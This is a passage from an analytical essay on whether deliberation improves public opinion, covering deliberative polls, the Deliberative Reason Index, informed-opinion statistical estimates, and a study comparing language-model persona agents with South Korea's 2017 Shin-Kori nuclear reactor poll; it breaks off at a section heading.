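Both patterns would also appear if the organizers had slanted the event. Suppose a briefing contains ten true facts, all about how prisons fail. Participants who study it will do better on a quiz and become more lenient, and those who study it hardest will probably change the most on both counts. A rise in knowledge shows that participants learned something, but not that they learned about both sides.

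### Single-peaked preferences

Another possible sign of improvement is that people's rankings of the options combine into a consistent majority choice. A majority's choices can be inconsistent even if every individual's ranking is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank coal, gas and wind as sources of electricity.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Coal | Gas | Wind |
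| Second choice | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Third choice | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Two-thirds of voters prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal. The majority's preferences go in a circle, so whatever the government builds, most people would rather have something else. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also pick the winner. If people first vote between coal and gas and then between the winner and wind, wind wins, but if they start with gas and wind, coal wins.

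The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. It can't arise if preferences are single-peaked, meaning the options can be placed along one line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Here the line might run from coal (cheap and dirty) through gas to wind (clean and, in this example, expensive). Groups 1 and 2 fit this line, but Group 3 doesn't, because it likes both ends better than the middle.

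Suppose Group 3 learns that gas is cleaner than coal and changes its ranking to wind, gas, coal. Gas now beats both coal and wind by two to one, so the majority preferences no longer form a circle. The groups still have different first choices, but they agree about how the options are related, which List and colleagues call "meta-agreement". This matters to anyone who wants to act on what the public would want after deliberating, because before Group 3 changed its ranking, every option lost to another by majority vote.

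In a group of any size, somebody will have an unusual ranking. List and colleagues therefore measure how close a group comes:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit a single line. If everyone fits, S is 1. With three options and no ties, S is at least 2/3, and with four it is at least 1/3, so values for different numbers of options aren't directly comparable.

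They calculated S for 13 issues in nine deliberative polls and sorted the issues by how much public attention each had received beforehand.

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, tax sharing) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High (New Haven airport, Australian republic, British monarchy) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

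The share of people whose rankings fit one line rose by an average of 0.10 across the 13 issues. The largest rise was on tax sharing in New Haven, from 68 to 106 of 132 people. Each half of that sample made most or all of its gain around the time it discussed the issue, so the discussions and expert panels probably caused the gain. The rest of the evidence is less varied than the number of issues suggests, because nine of the 13 come from the Texas electricity polls.

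People moved closer to single-peakedness without generally agreeing more on their first choices. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. On tax sharing, first choices were about as divided at the end as at the start. Pressure to back the group's favorite could have increased single-peakedness, since a unanimous group fits one line automatically, but it is a poor explanation of these results.

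A better rival explanation is that participants adopted a ready-made ranking from politicians or experts they identified with. To test this, List and colleagues divided participants by how much they knew at the end. On the ten issues with enough factual questions, S rose by an average of 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest, and the better informed gained more on every issue. List and colleagues take this as evidence that learning and thought caused at least part of the increase.

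The comparison is suggestive, but attentive people are also the most likely to adopt the organizers' framing of the problem. The New Haven questionnaire itself offered four degrees of tax sharing, from full local control to a state requirement. If participants adopted that framing, their preferences would have become more single-peaked whether or not it was the best way to think about taxes.

A ranking that doesn't fit the common line may also be sensible. Someone who lives beside the route of a planned gas pipeline might prefer wind, then coal, then gas. If deliberation led her to think only about cost and pollution, S would rise because she had stopped considering something that mattered to her. S also describes a group, so it can't show that any one person's opinions have become more coherent. A single person's ranking always fits some line if it has no ties.

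### Consistency between reasons and choices

The Deliberative Reason Index comes closer to testing whether people's opinions follow from their reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that two people should differ over what to do about an issue roughly as much as they differ in how they see it.

Participants first sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called "considerations", from the one they agree with most to the one they agree with least. The statements include facts and values. In the citizens' jury on the road through the Queensland rainforest, one statement was that erosion was permanently damaging the coral reefs, and another was that the participant didn't care what happened to the road. Participants then rank the possible policies, which in this case ranged from paving the road to closing it.

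For every pair of people, the researchers calculate how closely their considerations correlate (c) and how closely their policy rankings correlate (p). A pair is perfectly consistent if the two figures are equal. On a graph of p against c, its distance from perfect consistency is

d = |c − p| / √2

| Pair | Considerations (c) | Policies (p) | Distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
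| Disagree on both | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Share considerations but want different policies | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

The researchers combine the distances for all pairs into an index for the group, which is near 1 when most pairs are consistent and near 0 when the pattern looks random. Disagreement doesn't lower the score if people disagree as much about the considerations as about the policies.

The index rose in 16 of 19 forums, and 11 of those increases were significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test. Deliberation raised it by an estimated 0.11 on average. The Queensland jury had the largest gain, from −0.07 to 0.49. Its members agreed on many considerations from the start but disagreed about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this disagreement on years of misleading slogans from environmentalists and developers.

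Two studies had control groups, who filled in the same surveys without deliberating.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, with a briefing on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, with longer group-building and mindfulness exercises | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, control group | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Australian control group | 0.43 | 0.45 |

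These comparisons make it unlikely that people became more consistent just by answering twice, although each score in the table comes from at most 26 people. Across the 19 forums, only 387 of the 722 participants returned usable surveys, and those who filled in two long questionnaires may have been more careful thinkers than the rest.

Conformity could raise the index in a group that begins with more agreement on considerations than on policy. The Queensland jurors began this way, and Niemeyer and colleagues call this typical of many of their forums. In the last pair in the example above, c is 0.7 and p is 0.1. If both people adopt the group's favorite policies without reconsidering anything, p may rise to 0.7, and their distance then falls from 0.42 to zero. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity can't explain the gains, because if people gave in to the group on policy without changing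 their considerations, the two would no longer match and the index would fall. That holds for a group whose members already agree about as much on policy as on considerations.

The researchers' graphs provide a better argument, because they show that pairs who continued to disagree on both considerations and policies also became more consistent, which conformity doesn't easily explain. The researchers also point out that participants answered privately, but this is less reassuring given the Colorado experiment.

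A shared slant is harder to rule out, because the index would rise if experts persuaded everyone to see an issue the same way and draw the matching conclusions. Niemeyer and colleagues accept this in principle but think it unlikely when participants hear advocates from different sides. They designed the index without a standard for judging the content of anyone's views, so well-drilled partisans could score as highly as careful thinkers. The index can also rise when dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, the most skeptical members walked out after realizing that their views wouldn't prevail, and the score improved after they left.

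The forums that did the most group building at the start, for example by having participants write their own discussion rules, also tended to gain the most. The researchers think this builds trust and helps people cope with complicated issues. Trust might also make people more willing to go along with one another, which would have been worth testing separately.

An older measure of coherence is Converse's "constraint", which is how well one of a person's attitudes predicts another. For example, knowing that someone wants lower taxes may help you guess her views on public spending. Researchers compared the links between related attitudes before and after five British deliberative polls in the 1990s, and found less gain in consistency than the theory of deliberation predicts. This may be weaker evidence against deliberation than it seems, because people who take all their opinions from one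 party show a great deal of constraint, and may show less if they start to judge each proposal separately.

### Choosing between old and new opinions

A more direct approach is to show participants their answers from before and after the event, point out where the two sets differ, and ask which answers they stand by. Deliberative polls rarely do this, so researchers have to assume that the later answers are the considered ones.

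Economists have tried something similar with choices between lotteries. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students, some basic rules of rational choice, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C". Participants decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and real money depended on the answer. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules in such choices. Finally, the researchers showed participants where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted. For each conflict, participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

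The researchers also offered the reverse of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, to check whether people would accept any rule they were given. About 85 percent of participants accepted a typical sensible rule, and about 10 percent accepted a reversed one.

| Response to a conflict | Sensible rules (468 conflicts) | Absurd rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
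| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their rule-breaking choices as mistakes. The check was needed because people also changed their choices to fit an absurd rule a fifth of the time, as the second column shows. People who accept absurd rules may be unusually suggestible or confused, so it helps to look only at those who had accepted both versions of a rule. They changed their choices in 40 percent of conflicts with the sensible version and 19 percent of conflicts with the absurd one, which is similar to the overall gap.

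The gap disappeared in an online follow-up with 500 people. It tested one of the harder rules, that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when each is mixed in the same way with a third. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its absurd reverse in 31 percent too. Those who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop the sensible rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. So at least some of the revisions seem to come more from obeying a rule than from understanding why it makes sense.

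Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) later reanalyzed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found that the contrast between sensible and absurd rules was robust for only two of the six rules. One was the rule about A, B and C, and the other was the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change which of the first two you prefer. Their experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these rules, with a smaller effect. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

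Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got nearly the opposite answer. They dropped the absurd rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that made reasons for breaking a rule, such as avoiding regret, easier to see, and let participants revisit all their choices. Of the violations that the researchers could classify clearly, participants stood by about 70 percent and corrected about 30 percent.

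So whether people endorse their first choice or their revised one depends partly on how the researcher presents the conflict. This is a problem for any attempt to find out which views people hold on reflection by asking them, including having an AI system ask whether they accept its account of those views. Politics would probably be harder than lotteries, because political opinions seldom clearly break a simple rule that the person has accepted.

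Deliberative polls could still use the idea behind the absurd rules. Organizers could give some groups weak or irrelevant arguments for a proposal and others the best available ones, with equal time and equally confident speakers. If opinions moved just as far in both sets of groups, participants would seem to be responding more to the speakers than to their reasons. None of the polls discussed here included such a check.

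### Would people accept a change in their moral beliefs?

Researchers can also ask people in advance what would change their minds. In a 2022 project on AI alignment, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 Americans such questions about eight moral issues, including abortion, eating meat and border controls. Most said they would keep their belief even if an important fact turned out differently. For example, most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said they wouldn't change their minds if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their view on a moral issue within ten years.

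People may underestimate how much they would change their minds. Many Republicans in Dallas might also have said beforehand that nothing would change their views on immigration. The researchers also chose the facts, and although they based their choices on earlier respondents' comments, they may have missed the facts that mattered to a given person.

The same people were much more open to reflection as a way of making policy. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked whether each of seven processes leads to good policy, including democracy, long thought, and debate between well-intentioned experts. They then asked respondents to imagine a future society where everyone is wiser, better educated and well-meaning, and where each process had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. Support fell, but on average people still leaned toward agreement for every process except relying on friends and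 family.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence that people would accept the results of reflection. The respondents were online workers rather than a representative sample, and people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Most respondents also expected each process to end up closer to their own view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to support the process more. Accepting a policy is also different from accepting a belief, since someone may obey an abortion law that a fair debate produced and still think the debate reached the wrong answer.

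### Policy opinions and basic values

Nearly all the evidence from deliberative polls concerns opinions about policies, which depend partly on facts. A woman who wants less crime may stop supporting long sentences when she learns that they do little to prevent it, without changing what she cares about. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation could work this way, by helping people connect policies to the values and interests they already have. But they also think it could lead people to weigh their values differently, for example by giving more thought to the public interest.

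Learning which policies serve their values clearly moves people toward their full-consideration attitudes, but a change of values may also change what those attitudes would be. Neblo describes a way to tell the two apart. If people are learning, their general ideology should predict their policy opinions better after they deliberate. If they are switching from asking what they want to asking what everyone should do, ideology should predict those opinions less well. Smets and Isernia's figures for EuroPolis support neither account, because the link between general outlook and views on immigration hardly changed. However, both effects could have occurred and offset each other.

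The Texas polls asked which goal a utility should put first, a question somewhere between policies and values. The leading goal changed in all three places where List and colleagues had data.

| Poll | Leading goal before | Leading goal after |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Use renewable resources | Avoid depending on any one resource |
| Corpus Christi | Use renewable resources | Maintain environmental quality |
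| Abilene | Meet everyone's basic needs | Ensure adequate supply |

In Shreveport, the number of participants who put avoiding dependence first rose from 34 to 104 out of 232. So deliberation can change people's priorities as well as their choice of means. But these goals are not basic values. People in Corpus Christi who moved from renewables to environmental quality may have wanted clean air all along and realized that renewable energy was one way to get it.

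Deliberation may not have similar effects on beliefs about whether animals matter morally or how much the living owe to future generations. The panels on assisted dying considered a moral question, but we can't tell from their final votes whether anyone's values changed. If Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's respondents understood themselves correctly, new facts would change moral beliefs less than they change opinions about electricity.

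Basic values are also harder to test than policy opinions. Researchers can check whether a policy opinion fits a person's values, but they can check the values only against one another, and cruel values can be as consistent as kind ones. Asking people whether they endorse their new values is also circular. A man who comes to care more about equality than tradition will judge the change by his new values and probably approve, while his earlier self might have been appalled. Asking him beforehand which kinds of change he would accept avoids this problem, but if he is sure that he will never change, he may agree to almost anything.

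## Can statistics estimate what an informed public would think?

The organizers of a deliberative poll find out what an informed public thinks by recruiting a few hundred people, briefing them and giving them a weekend to argue. In the 1990s, some political scientists tried a cheaper method. They made "informed-opinion estimates" from ordinary surveys, using the answers of respondents who knew a lot about politics to estimate what everyone else would think if they knew as much.

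Counting only the well informed, the crudest method, could mislead because they tend to be richer and better educated than other people. If they favor lower taxes, the reason may be their incomes and not their knowledge. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, argued that ordinary surveys have a related fault, because political knowledge is scarce and unevenly spread, which distorts the mix of opinions they record. His method for separating the effects of knowledge from those of social position is similar to one Larry Bartels published in 1996.

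### How the method works

Researchers need three things from each person in a survey: an opinion, a score on a short quiz about politics, and personal characteristics such as age, income, education, religion and party. They then fit an equation that predicts the opinion from the other two. A common form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bK + cX + dKX

Here p is the probability that the person supports a proposal, K is the quiz score from 0 to 1, and X is a personal characteristic. A real model includes many characteristics, each with its own c and d. The logarithm on the left keeps p between 0 and 1. The last term, called an interaction, lets knowledge shift the opinions of different kinds of people by different amounts or in different directions.

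Next, the researchers set K to 1 for every person, leave the characteristics unchanged and recalculate each p. The average of the new values is the estimate of informed opinion. The difference between this estimate and the actual level of support is the "information effect".

Suppose a city surveys 100 people about charging drivers to enter the center. The numbers are invented, and the model is a straight line to keep the arithmetic short: p = 0.40 + 0.40K − 0.10X − 0.50KX, where X is 1 for car owners and 0 for everyone else.

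| Group | People | Quiz score (K) | Support now | Support if K were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car | 40 | 0.2 | 48% | 80% |
| No car | 10 | 0.8 | 72% | 80% |
| Car | 30 | 0.2 | 28% | 20% |
| Car | 20 | 0.8 | 22% | 20% |
| Everyone | 100 | | 39% | 50% |

Knowledge makes people without cars more supportive of the charge and car owners slightly less supportive. The estimate of informed support is 50 percent, an information effect of about 11 points. Two-thirds of the 30 people with high scores own cars, so if the city had polled only them, it would have found 39 percent support and concluded that knowledge makes no difference.

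Nobody in the example scored 1, so the last column extends the line beyond anyone the city actually surveyed.

### The gap between actual and informed opinion

In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels describes applying his version to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He found that individual votes fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. For example, if a certain kind of voter would back a candidate 90 percent of the time when fully informed, halfway between that and a coin flip's 50 percent would be 70 percent.

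Many of these errors canceled out across the electorate, but the popular vote still differed from the informed estimate by an average of three percentage points. In *The case for modelled democracy*, the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) reports that incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two. The same candidate would have won in all six elections. Similar studies suggest that informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, perhaps because voters there have more parties to switch between as they learn more.

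Opinions on policy show larger gaps. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus, in a 2003 book, estimated that full information would shift the average individual's probability of holding a view by 12.8 points and collective opinion by 6.5. So about half of the individual movement canceled out. The 21 deliberative polls were similar, with net change a little under half of gross change. The comparison is loose because gross change in the polls includes random answering, which is absent from a model's predictions.

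The direction of the shift depended on the subject. Althaus's informed public was more dovish on foreign policy but also more willing to get involved abroad. It was less conservative about the environment and equal rights, and more conservative about morality and the proper limits of government. This mixed pattern somewhat resembles the results of America in One Room in 2019, where Republicans moved left on immigration and Democrats moved right on several expensive new programs.

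### What counts as fully informed?

The quizzes behind these estimates mostly cover general politics, such as who holds a certain office, which party controls Congress and whether the budget deficit has grown. Ahlstrom-Vij defends them by arguing that people who know one such fact usually know many others. Even a five-question quiz predicts how well informed an interviewer judges someone to be and how much that person takes part in politics.

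A full-consideration attitude assumes unlimited information, and a quiz covers far less than that. In his own example, on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Ahlstrom-Vij had six quiz questions and dropped two because they were too easy. So a "fully informed" voter was someone with the top score on the remaining four.

A test of general political knowledge can also leave out the facts that matter most to a particular question. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, changed Americans' opinions in ways that general political knowledge didn't capture. The effect was greatest among people who already knew the most about politics. Someone with a perfect score on the test might therefore change her mind about prisons after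 seeing the crime figures, and an estimate based on the test would miss that change.

More worryingly, people who follow politics closely may pick up errors along with knowledge. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. In 1996 most Republicans said the deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had nearly vanished. Such mistakes are often most common among otherwise well-informed people, perhaps because they have learned what their side would like to be true. Raising everyone's quiz score to the maximum could then spread these mistakes throughout the simulated public.

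Ahlstrom-Vij answers part of this. Drawing on the political scientist John Zaller, he argues that well-informed people are good at finding leaders who share their values and taking positions from them, and that this is a reasonable division of labor. That may be a fair defense of partisan positions on abortion or welfare, but not of partisan beliefs about inflation, because whether prices rose faster in 1988 than in 1980 doesn't depend on anyone's values.

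### What should stay the same when people learn?

The estimate is supposed to describe the same people with more knowledge, so the researcher has to decide which of their traits more knowledge would not change. The referendum example shows how much the estimate depends on this choice. Ahlstrom-Vij fitted three models to data from the 1,467 people who gave complete answers in a 2017 survey. Of these, 49.4 percent said they had voted to remain.

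| Traits held constant | Informed support for Remain | Information effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| All of these and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

All three models point toward Remain, which Ahlstrom-Vij counts in their favor. But adding authoritarian attitudes to the second model halves the effect. He prefers to leave them out because what people learn early in life may affect whether they develop such attitudes. Two of the three questions that measured these attitudes were about the death penalty and stiffer sentences. Participants in the Manchester deliberative poll became more lenient about prison as they learned about crime, so holding such views constant could hide a real effect of knowledge. But a strict temperament might come first and make people both less interested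 in politics and more inclined to vote Leave, in which case omitting it would exaggerate the effect. A survey taken at a single time can't show which explanation is right.

This kind of estimate also cannot show whether people's knowledge led to their opinions or their opinions led them to learn more. Richard French raised this objection to a similar estimate of informed support for electoral reform in Canada.

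Another weakness of the referendum model is that it has a single coefficient for knowledge and no interactions, so it implies that learning moves every kind of voter toward Remain. But participants in deliberative polls often move in opposite directions.

Ahlstrom-Vij would nevertheless let estimates like these decide elections. In his "modelled democracy", everyone would answer a long interview instead of voting, and the estimate of what they would choose if informed would be the result. He argues that informed preferences are people's real preferences. A man who backs a policy because he wrongly thinks less immigration will help the economy may regret it when he learns the truth, and say it wasn't what he wanted. He is like Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box. Fred can discover his mistake by opening the boxes, but the model doesn't identify any mistake that a particular Leave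 voter made, so it gives him no reason to accept or reject. Yudkowsky's stricter rule for how people treat each other requires that a friend hear the argument before anyone acts on what he would have concluded.

The philosopher David Estlund objects that people who score high on the measure of knowledge might also share some unknown bias. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if the mere possibility of bias were enough to reject a system, no election would be legitimate. That is a good reply when bias is only a possibility, but here accounting for one extra trait removed half of the effect, and accounting for another of similar importance could remove most of the rest.

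### Comparing the estimates with a deliberative poll

We can test these estimates by checking whether people who learn about an issue come to hold the opinions the equation predicts. Sturgis (2003) came close to this test in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, comparing informed-opinion estimates in the style of Bartels and Althaus with the results of deliberative polling on the same sample.

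The two sets of estimates were broadly similar, which Sturgis took as some support for both methods. In both, knowledge strongly affected individual preferences across a range of prominent policy areas. Most of these effects canceled out, so overall opinion usually shifted only modestly, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

His reasoning is sound, because the two methods are likely to go wrong in different ways. In the equation, a difference in temperament can look like an effect of knowledge. A deliberative poll avoids this problem because it compares the same people before and after they deliberate. But a slanted briefing or the other people in the discussion can distort a poll, and neither affects an ordinary survey. For both methods to give the same wrong answer, these errors would have to coincide.

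The agreement is more impressive if it holds on issues where opinion moved a lot. Suppose a poll shifted opinion by 2 points on eight issues and by 12 points on two. A forecaster who predicted no change would be within 2 points on eight of the ten. When most shifts are small, any method that predicts little change will look broadly right, so only the large shifts show whether a method can predict the effects of deliberation.

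Similar totals can also hide differences in who moved, as Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with AI models suggested.

The agreement is surprising because Althaus, according to Ahlstrom-Vij, thought that being informed involves habits of thinking and background knowledge that nobody acquires in a couple of days. If a weekend of deliberation gives similar results anyway, those habits may matter less than he supposed, at least for the kinds of issue compared.

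The statistical estimate and the experiment agreed less well in Lauderdale (2013). *Does inattention to political debate explain the polarization gap* asked why members of Congress are more polarized than the public, and whether citizens would resemble them more if they paid more attention. Citizens who already knew where the parties stood on each issue had opinions distributed much like those of Congress, even after Lauderdale reweighted this group to match the whole public on political, social and demographic traits. But an experiment that gave people party cues and arguments closed only part of the gap.

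The reweighted survey suggested that attention to politics would polarize the public a great deal, while the experiment suggested a smaller effect. A few cues and arguments in a survey may be too weak to stand in for years of following politics, or people who follow politics may have been more partisan to begin with, in ways the survey didn't measure. Lauderdale thought both approaches had serious limits for finding out what people would think in other circumstances. The difference between the two estimates is a reason not to rely too much on the agreement Sturgis found.

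### Assumptions that a simulation would share

Someone who asks a language model to play a member of the public faces much the same problem as Bartels and Althaus. Suppose they want to predict what a retired farmer who has never thought about tax sharing would conclude after a weekend of study. A statistician would look at retired farmers who know a lot about politics. A language model has to rely on patterns in what people have already written and said, including people like the farmer who have already formed a view. Both methods use people who are already informed to predict what the farmer would think after learning more.

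The opinions of informed people can be used to estimate what a similar but uninformed man would think if he knew more. The estimate is reliable only if knowledge is the only important difference between them. But they chose to learn about politics and he didn't. They may be more curious or more trusting of experts, and a survey's list of characteristics or a page of biography may not record that difference. A longer biography helps only if it includes the traits that affect how he would respond to new information.

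The statistical estimate also leaves out conversation. It extrapolates each person alone, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, and it assumes that a discussion would produce no argument or compromise that informed people haven't already absorbed. Persona agents can argue with one another, but this helps only if they say what a person's real neighbors would have said.

Estimating informed opinion is hardest on unfamiliar subjects. Participants in the New Haven poll, for example, knew little about tax sharing until they deliberated on it. A statistician working from their first interviews would have had few well-informed people to learn from, so most of the estimate would have been extrapolated beyond the people in the survey.

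## Can language models simulate a deliberating public?

Statistical estimates of informed opinion leave out conversation, which a language model can at least imitate. A researcher can tell a model to answer as a 62-year-old farmer who votes conservative, create several hundred other personas the same way, and let these persona agents argue in small groups. Leike proposed something similar in 2023, although he wanted to train the model on recordings of real deliberation first.

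Early evidence on persona agents was mixed. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that a model given demographic profiles could reproduce some overall survey results. In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drifted toward the model's default opinion as they debated, regardless of their assigned party.

A simulated public has to start with the opinions of the people it represents, and those opinions then have to change as the people's own would. Checking the second requirement means comparing the simulation with a real deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, by Jang, Min and colleagues, uses one from South Korea.

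### The Shin-Kori poll, 2017

President Moon Jae-in came to office in 2017 promising to phase out nuclear power, and his government stopped work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were already 28.8 percent complete. After an outcry, he agreed to take advice from a deliberative poll. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, the organizers surveyed 20,000 people and chose 500 of the 5,981 who were interested, balancing them by gender, age and opinion on the reactors. Of these 500, 471 stayed to the end.

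Participants received 11 video lectures and a 70-page book with one chapter by each side. A month after their orientation, they met for three days. In each of four sessions they heard both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and questioned both sides. Many complained that an hour was too short, especially since they spent part of it agreeing on what to ask. They still learned about the issue. Kim, Lee and Lim (2018), in *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process*, report that the average score on a knowledge test rose from 2.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.0.

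Among participants who took a side, 57.0 percent supported resuming construction in the first survey, 59.3 percent after studying the materials, and 59.2 percent after the three-day forum. These nearly constant shares exclude undecided participants, who fell from 35.8 percent of the panel at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. In *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) report that about 130 participants, roughly a quarter of the panel, were still undecided when the forum began. Across the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting it from about 28 to 39 percent.

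So more than 100 people made up their minds during the forum. Unless others switched sides and offset them, they must have split in about the same proportions as the people who had already decided. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, reports that most of those who began undecided ended up in favor of resuming construction, and suggests that they chose what seemed practical. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* gives the official result as 59.5 percent for resuming, with 53.2 percent wanting the country to rely less on nuclear power. People can support finishing two partly built reactors and still want fewer in the long run. President Moon followed the panel on both points.

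### Rebuilding the panel with language models

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, chosen so that their mix of starting opinion, sex and age matched the panel's. Each agent's profile listed the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors, so the model had to infer it.

The agents chose between resuming and halting, read short summaries of the case for each, and chose again. They then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent read the transcript so far and added two to four sentences. After each round, the researchers asked every agent the question again in private. They ran the procedure with six models. The table shows the share of agents who chose resuming. Its last column comes from a version without debate, described below.

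| | Start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

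The models' starting support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent, and only Claude Haiku's was close enough to the real panel's 57 percent for chance to explain the difference. Reading the summaries moved five of the six models toward halting, while the panel moved slightly toward resuming. Qwen finished this stage about two points from the panel, but only after falling 28 points from a start that was much too high. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting. GPT-4.1-mini's majority was only 50.9 percent, but its support for resuming was still 10 points below the panel's, more than chance would explain.

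The agents were much better at ranking groups by their support for the reactors than at predicting the level of that support. Jang and colleagues found 21 cases in which two groups of real respondents, divided by sex, age, region or party, differed in support by more than 5 points at the start. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna ranked the two groups correctly in all 21, and the other models did so in 17 or 18. But the models' estimates of a typical group's support were off by 10 to 32 points.

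The researchers also asked the question with an undecided option. The undecided share fell during the debates in every model, as it had in the panel. It fell from 37 to 9 percent in GPT-4.1-mini and from 31 to 7 percent in Qwen, fairly close to the panel's fall from 36 to 3 percent. Other models were further off. GPT-6-luna began with 67 percent undecided, and Claude Haiku still had 27 percent undecided at the end.

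This result is easy to overlook because Jang and colleagues report it in an appendix and their main measure ignores the undecided. But most of the change in the real poll came from undecided people taking a side, so the result counts in the simulations' favor. It doesn't show that the agents weighed anything, since a model may pick a side after three rounds of arguing regardless. The agents' final answers also didn't match the panel's. Between 13 and 29 percent of the agents would have had to answer differently to produce the same three-way split, compared with about 3 percent for two random samples drawn from the same distribution of opinions.

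### Agents that never hear one another

To test whether the debates caused the changes, Jang and colleagues ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue". Each agent spoke for three rounds as before but saw only its own earlier statements. If the agents had been persuading one another, removing the others should have changed the outcome. In four of the six models, the final share in favor of resuming differed from the debate result by less than 3 points. The difference was about 6 points for Qwen and 9 for Claude Haiku.

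The researchers got a similar result from a larger set of debates on Korean environmental and family policy, in which each room had six agents, three starting on each side. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 percent of agents changed sides in the debates and 39 to 44 percent in the monologues. In five of the six models, the average final count differed between debates and monologues by less than half an agent per room. Hearing the others had a small effect in individual rooms, where a debate and a monologue differed by 0.2 to 0.6 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did.

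People can also change their minds without a discussion, as the Australian citizens' jury and Minozzi and colleagues' experiment suggested, so this is a less serious problem than it sounds. The Shin-Kori organizers did not ask anyone to spend three days thinking alone, so there is no human monologue to compare with the simulated one.

The makeup of the group offers a better comparison. At the AmericaSpeaks town halls, people's final opinions depended partly on who else sat at their table. GPT-6-sol's agents showed little of this effect. On six of seven questions, rooms that began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly split all ended close together, usually on the side that most personas had favored in a survey beforehand. In one set of GPT-6-luna's rooms, all six agents began by wanting the government to improve school curricula and ended by wanting it to expand childcare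 instead. People who agree at the start of a discussion rarely end up with the opposite view. On some questions, such as climate technology, the starting mix did affect the agents' final opinions.

Jang and colleagues also tested how agents respond to the source of an argument. They gave each Shin-Kori agent a statement against its current position and varied only the source label.

| Label on the same statement | Agents who switched sides, GPT-6-sol | Range across six models |
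|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 93% | 81–93% |
| No source | 75% | 36–91% |
| An expert | 34% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

Trusting experts more than fellow participants is human and might even be sensible. But people don't usually drop a position because they are shown a contrary statement and told they made it a minute ago. The agents seem to have kept their answers consistent with the preceding text, which would also explain why a monologue works about as well as a debate.

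### The effect of one sentence

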